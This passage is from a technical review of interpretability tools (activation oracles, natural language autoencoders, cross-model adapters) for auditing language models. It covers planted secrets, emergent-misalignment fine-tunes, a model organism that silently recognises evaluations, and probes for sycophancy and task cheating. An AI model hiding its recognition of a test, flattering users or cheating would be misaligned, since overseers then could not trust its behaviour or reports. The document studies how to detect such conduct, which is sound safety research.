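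An explainer that succeeds on such a model may only have detected a crude, constant imprint of the fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they fine-tuned their Taboo models without any unrelated data and interpretability methods worked unrealistically well. They now mix in ten unrelated chat examples for every example about the secret.

Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data considerably reduces the imprint. Minder and colleagues found a clear drop when they added one web passage for every ten fine-tuning documents, and with equal amounts of each, none of their agents averaged more than 2. However, the models also absorbed the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. A low score on a heavily mixed model can therefore mean that the model had learned less for the agent to find.

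The oracles were tested on models fine-tuned partly on chat data, which made up about 90 per cent of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models and half of it for the models that give bad advice. A score of 21 per cent on such a model is modest, but more impressive than a high score on a model fine-tuned without chat data.

Even with mixing, these models are poor substitutes for models that have had ordinary post-training, the broad training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace that their method could read. When they subtracted a pretrained model from a chat model with a planted topic, the agent still identified the topic, so the narrow fine-tuning had left a stronger trace than all the chat-tuning. They are also unsure whether mixing removes every artefact. Cywiński and colleagues note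 that their secrets come from a single round of supervised fine-tuning, and that secrets that arise in a longer process might be spread more thinly through the model.

The tests show whether an explainer can find one planted habit in an otherwise nearly unchanged model. A developer's new release differs from the last one in many ways, and the difference between the two models' activations would contain all of them at once.

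### Autoencoders and activation differences

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran similar tests on the four natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. They first checked whether an NLA can describe a vector produced by arithmetic, since the difference between two activations is not itself the activation of any text. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". When the activations were taken at the words, 80 to 87 per cent of the explanations contained the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

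Next they measured how well each NLA rebuilds activations from fine-tuned versions of its model, using the fraction of variance explained (FVE). FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12 for Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed for the two Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the game. Fine-tuning had moved the Llama activations furthest, but this explains only part of the drop, because the larger Gemma model lost little despite a fairly large shift.

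Qwen2.5-Coder may be the most informative case. Its developers continued training the base model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the NLA reconstructed its activations too poorly to be usable on it. Qwen2.5-Coder was the only heavily modified model tested, but the result suggests that an explainer that can read light fine-tunes of its model cannot read every model derived from it.

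A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanation mentions what fine-tuning added, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested that separately. They gave the NLAs the differences in activations between Taboo models and the originals. At the best token positions, at least one of four explanations named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Those positions come before the user's message, where the activations are the same in every conversation, so the NLAs were detecting a constant effect of fine-tuning rather than a response to the user.

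They also used the procedure of Minder and colleagues to grade four methods on three released models that give bad advice, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. Each grade below is the average of five attempts. The black-box agent could send the models up to five prompts.

| Bad advice about | Minder and colleagues' method | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
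| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did worst of the three interpretability methods, partly because its explanations usually open with a label for the text's genre and format and mention the subject only in passing. The agent that read them mistook the recurring label for the main finding.

The oracle's average of 3.18 is well above the 2 that Karvonen and colleagues reported, but this doesn't show that it reads fine-tuned models better. The target models appear to be among those that Minder and colleagues had selected for their pronounced emergent misalignment, which would make higher grades easier to achieve. If their fine-tuning included no chat data, it would also have left stronger traces in the models.

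Further training on differences made one NLA much better at finding secret words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it on analogies and on six of the 20 Taboo models, using the usual reward for reconstruction plus a bonus whenever an explanation contained the right word. They used seven more Taboo models to choose the settings and the last seven for the final test. In that test, the Qwen NLA named the secret word in 35.8 per cent of explanations, up from 9.2 per cent, and rarely named a word that belonged to a different model. The smaller Gemma NLA improved less, from 5.9 to 10 per cent.

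Awarding the bonus requires knowing the secret, so the bonus is a label. The gain therefore does not show whether more self-supervised data would help. The test models also differed from the training models only in their secret words, so it is unclear whether the extra training would help with other kinds of secret.

### Retraining an oracle on the suspect model

An auditor who doesn't know a suspect model's secret could still adapt an oracle to the model by retraining it on the model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make the oracle worse at reading the model. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on activations from each version, using the same training questions and texts each time.

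The effect was clearest for models fine-tuned only on Taboo data that gave hints willingly. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35 per cent of the time.

A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer. A plausible explanation is that the word affected all of the training activations but was irrelevant to the training answers, so the oracle learnt to ignore it. If that is right, running more unlabelled text through the suspect model would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

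The effect was much weaker for models that had learnt to refuse questions about their word, and all the oracles did worse on those models. The experiments cover only one base model and five words.

The 94 per cent is much higher than the 21 per cent that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Taboo, and much of the gap may come from how the two groups built their target models and took activations from them. Bersia and Gaintseva used no chat data to build theirs. They also took activations from the target's replies, some of which contained hints, so an oracle could sometimes have recovered the hint and guessed the word from it.

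### A state that changes from prompt to prompt

The Taboo and gender models have the same secret in every conversation, so a constant imprint can reveal it. Auditors also want to know about temporary states, such as whether a model has recognised that a particular prompt is a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, and it may not mention in its written reasoning that it recognised the test.

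*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for which this can be checked. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning but to keep adding the sign, which serves as a label for each prompt. When the system prompt identified the model as one of this family, it added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU exam questions. When the system prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the figure was 0.1 per cent.

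The researchers trained an activation oracle on the original Qwen model, so it could not have learned what the sign meant. They gave it an activation from just before the fine-tuned model started reasoning and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.632, where 0.5 is guessing. A copy of the original model without oracle training scored 0.362 on the same question, but 0.580 with its best wording and layer, so training the oracle added little.

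Other methods were not reliable either. The best linear probe reached 0.661. The best score, 0.717, came from the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into words by estimating its average effect through the later layers. All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of several versions of its method on the same prompts. The oracle's highest score, 0.716, came from BBH, a set of reasoning problems where the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make" and that first word nearly determines whether the sign will appear.

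The oracle may still be detecting a real signal. On EvalAwareBench, a set of prompts designed to study awareness of evaluations, it reached 0.702, while the probe with the best overall score stayed near chance. Some of the oracle's failures may also come from the label or from when the activation was taken. The label mostly tracks exam-like features such as fixed answer formats, and hardly responds to cues about the purpose of a request. If the model recognises a test only partway through its reasoning, no explainer could find that recognition in an activation taken before the reasoning starts.

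## Can an explainer read a different model?

An explainer can often read a lightly fine-tuned copy of its target because fine-tuning leaves most of the directions that represent concepts unchanged. Models trained separately may have activations of different sizes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Qwen3-4B uses 2,560. Even if the sizes match, the same concept will have different directions in the two models, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties a concept to a particular direction.

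Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations with those of other models on the same text. The average similarity was 0.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B, even though both models use 4,096 numbers per token, and 97 per cent for Llama-3-8B, the previous release of the same Llama model.

To read an unrelated model, an explainer therefore needs a learned map from one space to the other. The simplest kind is a matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns the two-number vector (3, 1) into the three-number vector (1, 6, 4), changing the number of dimensions and the orientation. The practical questions are how much data it takes to learn a good map and whether anyone has to label that data.

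### Five explainers for one Llama model

Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe SAE directions from Llama-3.1-8B. The training data was labelled: the descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models summarise the texts that activate each direction most strongly. Each explainer received the direction in place of a word in its prompt and learned to produce the description. Five models served as explainers: Llama-3.1-8B itself, its chat version, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B. For the last two, each direction was first passed through a matrix, with a separate matrix for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

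The first test used 1,550 SAE directions held out from training. The other two used kinds of vectors the explainers had not trained on: full activations from web text, and differences between the activations for paired prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

Two scores, each with a maximum of 100, measure the quality of a description. For the judge score, GPT-4.1-mini rates how well the description matches the one in the catalogue. This works only for SAE directions, because the other vectors have no existing descriptions. The simulator score, like the auto-interpretability score for predictive concept decoders, is the correlation between the vector's real strengths across tokens and the strengths a model predicts from the description alone. The real strength at a token is the dot product of the vector with the target's activation there. If the real strengths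 for three tokens are 0, 1 and 5 and the predictions are 0, 2 and 10, the correlation is perfect, because doubling every value doesn't change it.

| Explainer | Held-out directions (judge) | Held-out directions (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
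| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrix | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained matrix | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest training direction | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The second-to-last row shows a lookup that returns the description of the most similar direction in the training set. The last row shows the SelfIE method at the best of five injection strengths.

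On held-out directions, Qwen did nearly as well as the Llama models and clearly better than the lookup. On full activations, it scored less than half as high as Llama-3.1-8B, and lower than a Llama model with no training. This is likely because Qwen's matrix was trained only on SAE directions, so there was no guarantee it would translate other vectors properly. The 8B Llama models needed no matrix, and what they learnt from SAE directions carried over to full activations much better.

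The results for the 70B model support this explanation. In one version, Li and colleagues first trained the matrix on web text that both models had processed, choosing it to minimise

‖h_E − Π · h_M‖

where h_M is the target's activation, h_E is the explainer's activation for the same token, and Π is the matrix. This step needs no labels, and it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, though. In the other version, the matrix started out random and training could change it only through low-rank updates (the restricted changes that a LoRA adapter makes), which may not be enough to repair a random matrix. Li and colleagues did not try pretraining the matrix for Qwen, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's deficit would remain.

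The judge score is an underestimate because the labels are noisy. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed about 28 per cent of the failures to plain errors by the explainer and over 40 per cent to poor catalogue descriptions. The catalogue's own descriptions got a simulator score of 43.3, slightly below the trained explainer's 45.1.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of labelled descriptions. With 1,024 directions per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final judge score and 89 per cent of its final score on full activations, compared with 35 and 46 per cent for Qwen. An explainer that starts close to its target therefore needs far fewer labels. These results don't show what more unlabelled text would add.

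### Is a model its own best explainer?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can be trained to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can be trained to explain them. But Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the judge scored its chat version's explanations at 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B's own at 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the lookup.

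The same advantage appeared on two further tasks. In the first, the experimenters replace some of the target's activations for one prompt with those for another, and the explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen. In the second, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 58.1 per cent on Qwen. When Llama was the target, Llama was the better explainer on both tasks, so Qwen's higher scores on itself do not simply reflect a stronger model.

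Most of the advantage in these two results could come from the explainer behaving like the target, rather than from reading its activations. In the hint task, the explainer receives no activations, and a copy of the target can do well simply because it would answer the question as the target does. In the replacement task, Qwen still scored 59.9 per cent on itself when trained without the replacement activation, which is higher than Llama scored with it.

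### Adapters for four model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) describes explainers that read models from other families. The target models came from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, and the main explainer was Qwen3-4B. A trained adapter with about 241 million parameters converts a single activation into 64 vectors that take the place of words in the explainer's prompt. The adapter is more flexible than a matrix.

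Training has two stages. The alignment stage is self-supervised and uses about 357,000 short texts. The explainer stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that led up to the activation. The instruction stage trains the adapter together with a LoRA adapter on the explainer, using about 951,000 question-answer pairs that Qwen3-14B wrote from the texts. Removing the alignment stage made the answers worse, whether the instruction stage used about half of the question-answer pairs or all of them. The researchers did not vary the number of texts in the alignment stage, so they have no scaling curve for it.

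The questions are of three types. Classification questions ask about properties such as tone or topic, fact-retrieval questions ask for details such as a person's profession, and gist questions ask for a one-sentence summary. The scores below are averages over 1,500 questions of all three types. They use BERTScore, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer using their vectors in another language model, so paraphrases can score well too.

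| Target model | Explainer | What the researchers trained for this target | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.347 |

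In the rows marked "adapter only", the explainer keeps the LoRA weights it learnt while reading the other target model, and only the adapter is new. This lowers accuracy slightly for Llama and apparently not at all for Qwen, but the Qwen explainer trained in full seems to have used an older recipe with a smaller LoRA adapter, so the Qwen comparison is not like for like. Still, an explainer's ability to answer questions about one model's activations seems largely reusable for another model.

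The advantage of self-explanation almost disappears in UAV's tests. Llama explained its own activations only slightly better than the smaller Qwen3-4B did, and slightly worse than Qwen3-14B did. For Gemma-3-4B's activations, the difference between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B as explainers was within the margin of error. Extra size may therefore make up for a lack of similarity, though the Qwen explainers may also have benefited from reference answers written by a Qwen model. These results differ less from those of Li and colleagues than they seem to, because UAV tests the adapters on the kind of vector they were trained on, whereas Qwen's largest deficits in the earlier study were on a kind not used in training.

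The nearly tied explainers are also often wrong. Two language models checked a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers about its own activations against the source text. On fact retrieval, 64 to 70 per cent of answers were at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30 per cent were at least partly right about the details. On gist questions, the figures were 8 to 16 per cent for the topic and 4 to 6 per cent for the details. For a news item about Syria withdrawing its security forces from parts of Lebanon, the explainer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. Classification is also a weak test of transfer, because fine-tuning the explainer improved its answers considerably even when it received no activation.

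One reason to use a different model anyway is to save compute. UAV can store activations before training starts, so it doesn't have to keep the target in GPU memory. With Gemma-3-12B as the target, each pass through the instruction data took 11.6 GPU-hours with a 4B explainer and 26.5 with a 12B one, and the smaller explainer's loss was only slightly higher.

### Lending a large explainer to small models

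UAV still trained its explainers on question-answer pairs. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlabelled text is enough to connect a new model to an existing explainer. It trained explainers for SAE directions from three sizes of Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 27B), using Neuronpedia descriptions as labels. It first removed most of the descriptions, because only 11.5 per cent of a sample of 200 directions had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description.

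Their adapter is a matrix W plus a constant vector b, which they trained to predict the 27B model's activation for a token from the smaller model's activation for the same token. An SAE direction v is something added to an activation, so they translated it by the change it causes in the adapter's output:

A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

The constant b cancels out. The researchers then gave Wv to the 27B explainer, whose weights stayed fixed. For comparison, they trained each small model on 24,000 labelled descriptions to explain its own directions. The score is the percentage of explanations that a language model judged to agree with the catalogue. The judging rules were fairly lenient, and also accepted broader, narrower or closely associated concepts.

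| Directions from | Explainer | Standard descriptions | Best descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Itself | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 |

Each column covers 1,000 directions, and "best" refers to descriptions that passed a stricter quality filter. The borrowed explainer roughly matched the 1B model's own explainer, with gains small enough to be due to chance, and did somewhat worse than the 4B model's own. This is a good result because the borrowed explainer had never trained on a labelled direction from either model.

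The procedure uses some labels. Meng and colleagues chose when to stop training each adapter by testing it on 200 labelled directions from the small model. They kept those directions out of the two test sets in the table, but someone working with a new model would need a few labels or another stopping rule. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Matching activations token by token requires both models to split text the same way. All Gemma 3 models do, but models from different families usually don't. UAV's alignment stage avoids this problem because it compares texts instead of activations. Gemma models of different sizes are also likely to be more alike than models from different developers. Meng and colleagues chose layers about a quarter of the way through each model because earlier work found that layers at similar depths produce similar activations.

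Meng and colleagues also varied the amount of labelled data for the 27B explainer. On the best descriptions, its score rose from 1.2 with no training to 41.3 with 1,500 labelled directions and 56.1 with 48,000. Most of the gain came from the first 1,500, as with Llama in the earlier study, and each later doubling added about three points on average. They did not report how explanations improve with the amount of unlabelled text used for the adapter, so their results don't show how much self-supervision can improve this kind of transfer.

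### Three claims about transfer

"Universal" could mean three things. The most ambitious in terms of training is that a single explainer can learn from many models at once. The UAV researchers trained a separate adapter for each target model, and usually a LoRA adapter too, although UAV's name suggests a single explainer. The explainers share a starting point or, with adapter-only training, LoRA weights learnt from one other model. None of the three papers reports training one explainer on several models together, so it is unknown whether this would produce a more general explainer.

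All three papers support the weaker claim that an explainer can be adapted to a new model with some data from that model. In order of decreasing labelled data, Li and colleagues trained every explainer on labelled directions from the target model, UAV's adapter-only version reuses what the explainer learnt about answering questions, and Meng and colleagues used unlabelled text, plus 200 labelled directions to decide when to stop training.

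Nobody has yet shown the third claim, that an explainer can read a separately trained model without any data from that model. Every target in UAV had its own adapter, so none was wholly unseen. If the two models' activations differ in size, the explainer needs some map between them. A fairer first test would be to train an explainer only on Llama-3-8B and apply it directly to Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations are very similar. Li and colleagues had both models but used Llama-3-8B only as an explainer.

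For an auditor who can run text through the new model, needing unlabelled data is a minor inconvenience. A greater worry is that the adapter might remove what she is looking for. Suppose fine-tuning has added the same vector c to all of a model's activations, as the imprint of a secret word might. An adapter trained on that model can reach exactly the same loss as before by changing its constant from b to b − Wc:

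W(h + c) + b − Wc = Wh + b

The explainer would then receive the same vector as if the fine-tuning had never happened. This risk remains theoretical, since none of the three papers tests a model with a planted secret. It resembles an earlier result, though, in which activation oracles retrained on a suspect model learnt to ignore its secret word. An auditor who also has the original model could avoid the problem by training the adapter on that model and then translating only the difference between the two models' activations, since Wc does not depend on the constant.

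## Can explainers handle unfamiliar text, questions and layers?

The text, question or layer may be new to an explainer even when it is applied to the model it was trained on. New text alone isn't necessarily a major obstacle, since activation inversion worked on many languages and subjects absent from its training data. Activation oracles must also answer questions, and so far they have done much better on yes-or-no questions about a text than on open questions about a model's reasoning.

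### Seven held-out classification tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven yes-or-no tasks left out of training. Each task had 250 examples, and the oracle answered each example three times, with the question's wording chosen at random each time. It received a single activation, from one token before the end-of-text marker.

The tasks vary in how much they resemble the training data. The last column below is a judgement based on the paper's example questions.

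| Held-out task | Example question | Closest training task |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a historical figure | Is this person a male? | Gender: "Am I reading about a male person here?" |
| Headlines about Trump, Obama or China (three tasks) | Is this headline about China? | Named entities: "Does this text mention London?" |
| News topic | Is this article about Sports? | None very close |
| Singular or plural subject | Is this sentence referring to one individual? | Verb tense, loosely |
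| Language | Is this text written in English? | None |

Four of the seven are therefore similar to something in the oracle's training. The gender task still requires some generalisation, because the training example is a sentence about a writer's career and the test example is just a name, "Margaret of Clisson".

On all four target models, the oracles beat untrained copies of the target, which scored near chance. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the prompt's format lowered the untrained models' scores, so some of this gain may come from learning how to respond to the prompt. The oracles trained only on system-prompt questions did less well, unsurprisingly, since they had no training on classification. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle scored somewhat low, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to a learning rate that didn't suit classification.

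Luick's multi-layer oracles outperformed the single-layer ones most on language and singular or plural subjects, two of the least familiar tasks. The single-layer oracles' low scores on these tasks could mean that performance falls as tasks become less like those in training, but the gain from extra layers suggests that using a single layer also lowered the scores.

### Layers between and below the trained ones

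On classification, the oracles did well at the three trained depths (25, 50 and 75 per cent) and at two untrained ones (33 and 66 per cent). They did substantially worse at 0 and 10 per cent.

Both successful new depths lie between trained ones. Since layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, an activation at 33 per cent depth probably resembles those at 25 and 50 per cent. Bauer and colleagues observed that the first layer's activations point in quite different directions from the rest, and that similarity between layers is fairly stable after the first layer.

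Karvonen and colleagues think two problems contribute to the failure in early layers. The first is that the information may not have reached the last token yet. With the headline "Obama Sticks to a Deadline in Iraq", attention has to carry Obama's name to the last token, and a few layers may not be enough. The second is that the name may have arrived in a form that the oracle never learnt to read. Either explanation predicts low scores at 0 and 10 per cent depth.

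A linear probe trained on the same early activations would help to show whether the oracle fails because the information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. If the probe did well where the oracle failed, the information must be present, and the unfamiliar input would explain the failure. If the probe failed too, the information might be missing or just hard to extract with a linear classifier, and an oracle trained on early layers could show which. An easier check would be to change the layer number in the oracle's prompt, since the oracle wasn't trained on that number either. Experimenters could label an activation from 10 per cent depth as coming from 25 per cent and see whether the answers improve.

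On all three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles did worse with activations from 75 per cent depth than from 50 per cent. Unfamiliarity with the layer can't explain this, because they had trained equally on both. The secrets may be less readable at 75 per cent depth, perhaps because the target model is already computing its refusal by then. Fine-tuning the target might also have changed the later activations more, making them less like those the oracles were trained on. Classification scores were similar at the two depths, so a layer that works well on easy tests may be a poor choice for an audit.

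### Questions about a model's reasoning

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues applied the released oracles mainly to reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. They took activations from the middle layer, so the target model and the layer were familiar, but the text and most of the questions were not.

Claude Opus judged 49.4 per cent of 77 answers to be generic, which made them too vague to be useful. One example was the claim that the model was uncertain about its initial calculation, which fits a great deal of mathematical reasoning. More specific answers were often invented. When the target was counting circular arrangements of plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". That word is a common textbook example of counting with repeated items, so the oracle may have recognised the type of problem and made up the details.

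The table lists the main tests, roughly from the most to the least familiar. F1 combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that were predicted, and its maximum is 1.

| Task | Form of answer | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the previous tokens | Text | F1 of 0.45 | 0.20 for a language model given the same tokens |
| Predict the next tokens | Text | F1 of 0.38 | 0.30 for a language model given the same tokens |
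| Why is the target changing course? | Choice of four | 66% | 47% for a language model given the same tokens |
| Did the user's opinion sway the target? | Yes or no | AUROC of 0.60 | 0.77 for a probe |
| Why is the target changing course? | Open | About 10% correct and specific | |
| What information is missing? | Open | 0 of 54 | |
| What number will the target produce? | Open | The same few numbers each time | |

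The oracles did best at predicting nearby tokens, the task in most of their training examples. The multiple-choice result is less impressive than it looks because the test had only 15 questions, so 66 against 47 per cent means about ten right answers against seven.

The oracles could also detect steering too weak to affect the text noticeably. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target's activations. A language model given the target's reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's answer described someone contemplating the mysteries of the sea. Although the oracle had not encountered such altered activations before, the system-prompt data includes a pirate persona, so the concept was familiar. Jakkli and colleagues think the constant change that fine-tuning makes to activations may act like this steering, which would explain why oracles do well on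 models with planted secrets.

In the number test, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning first. The oracle output 10 or 12 whether the correct answer was −8369 or 138. The target may have been unable to solve the harder problems, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. The target might compute even that sum only after the middle layer. Jakkli and colleagues add that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's likely answers, but they did not check this rigorously.

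The test about the user's opinion used moral dilemmas in which a stated preference reliably changed the target's verdict. The post gives the oracle's AUROC as 0.60 in one place and around 0.55 in another. This difference hardly matters, because the test used only ten prompts with the preference and ten without, and the standard error would be about 0.13 if each prompt supplied one piece of reasoning. The probe's 0.77 is probably too high because Jakkli and colleagues measured it on the probe's own training data. The oracle's near-chance result may also be partly due to scoring, since Bauer and colleagues found that similar oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question.

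For the missing-information test, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took activations at 54 neutral phrases in the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle flagged missing information in 78 per cent of cases for the incomplete problems and 59 per cent for the complete ones, where nothing was missing. It never identified the missing fact, though the post's summary lists one success. The researchers then inserted the phrases from the complete problems into reasoning about the incomplete ones, changing the context but not the tokens. The oracle's answer changed in only one of 54 cases. As with the early layers, it is unclear whether the oracle failed to detect the information or the activations didn't contain it.

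The most extensive test covered 2,300 points at which the target model was about to change course. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for about 10 per cent of them, or about 5 per cent excluding cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 further cases, the researchers changed the earlier mistake but kept the tokens at the test point the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, but each time it repeated a word from just before that point, so it may only have recovered nearby text.

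Finally, Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on three politically sensitive topics that Qwen models censor. Over nine questions, it detected censorship five times with activations and seven times without them. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, so the facts were already in its weights.

Jakkli and colleagues say these results meaningfully lowered their opinion of current oracles, but add that they may have tested the oracles badly or on the wrong problems. They blame the training data more than the general approach, and they write in the ICML 2026 abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, that the limitations look fixable.

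### Are the questions simply too hard?

An oracle's failures matter more if other methods can answer the same questions. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced nine difficult tasks about models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning, and with TF-IDF, a simple method that classifies a text by how often it uses particular words. It did not test an activation oracle. Each task has a version with unfamiliar data, such as a new subject.

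For most tasks the score is

g² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of positive cases that a method identifies and TNR is the share of negative cases. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a method that always answers "yes" scores 1 × 0 = 0.

One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the unfamiliar version. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing because it nearly always predicted that Qwen3-32B would stop. So a model's activations contain at least some information about what it will do next, even when a capable language model can't find that information in the text.

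Detecting sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) was harder. On moral dilemmas like those in training, a linear probe scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2, given a few examples, scored 0.825. When the target instead judged whether comments were sarcastic, both scores fell to about chance, and TF-IDF's score fell the least. A measure of how undecided the target was between the two answers had an AUROC of 0.83 on its own. An explainer could therefore do well on this task by detecting uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

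On another task, predicting the target's later stated confidence, no method scored above 0.48 on familiar data, and all were near chance on unfamiliar data. Probes or TF-IDF beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the testbed's ICML 2026 abstract, reports that no method was best on every task and that human reviewers often did no better than chance.

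Bauer and colleagues' specialised oracles matched linear probes on these tasks, so the oracle format itself does not prevent good scores. But success after special training is weak evidence of how an oracle would handle a question it had never been trained on.

Training data less like the test sometimes worked better. The stopping task's final test always used mathematical problems, but the SAE probes and TF-IDF did better after training on a mixture of chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and other reasoning than after training on mathematical puzzles. The same was true of linear and SAE probes that predicted whether Gemma-3-27B would, out of frustration, use a command that it believed would delete it. Ivanova and colleagues think the variety of the mixture is the likely reason, which fits the evidence that varied data improves activation oracles.

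### Why yes-or-no questions are easier

An oracle can score well on classification but poorly on open questions, because a yes-or-no question already contains a candidate answer. Suppose an oracle gives the right answer nine times as much weight as each wrong one, and picks answers in proportion to their weights. It is right 9/10 = 90 per cent of the time with two options, and 9/12 = 75 per cent of the time with four. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy falls to 9/1,008, or about 0.9 per cent, although it has read the activation equally well in each case. Real answers aren't all equally plausible, but the example shows how a signal strong enough for classification can be nearly useless for an open question.

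Scores depend on practice with the type of question as well as on the number of options. The activation oracles had trained on about five times as many yes-or-no questions as open ones, and they scored higher on yes-or-no questions about the invented biographies from the fine-tuning tests. The target models showed the opposite pattern. They answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50 per cent. They had learnt the facts from biographies and interviews, and their knowledge didn't transfer well to a different form of question.

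The two kinds of test also cover different subjects. The held-out classification questions concern what a text says or how it is written, while most of Jakkli and colleagues' questions concern what the model has inferred. Asking the same question about the same activations in both forms would show how much the form matters. The questions about why the target changes course nearly do this, but the multiple-choice version was very small and used different examples.

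### Scoring by distance from training

A single out-of-distribution average hides these differences. One oracle might score 90 per cent on the four tasks closest to training and 55 per cent on the other three, while another scores 75 per cent on all seven. Both average 75 per cent, but the second is probably the better choice for an audit unlike the training tasks.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares oracles trained on two data mixtures, one designed for activation oracles and one for a model that reads whole conversations. It reports their AUROC on five kinds of misbehaviour or unusual behaviour.

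| Training mixture | Sycophancy | Harm under pressure | Cheating on tasks | Unusual conversations | Leaking values | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for oracles | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.849 |
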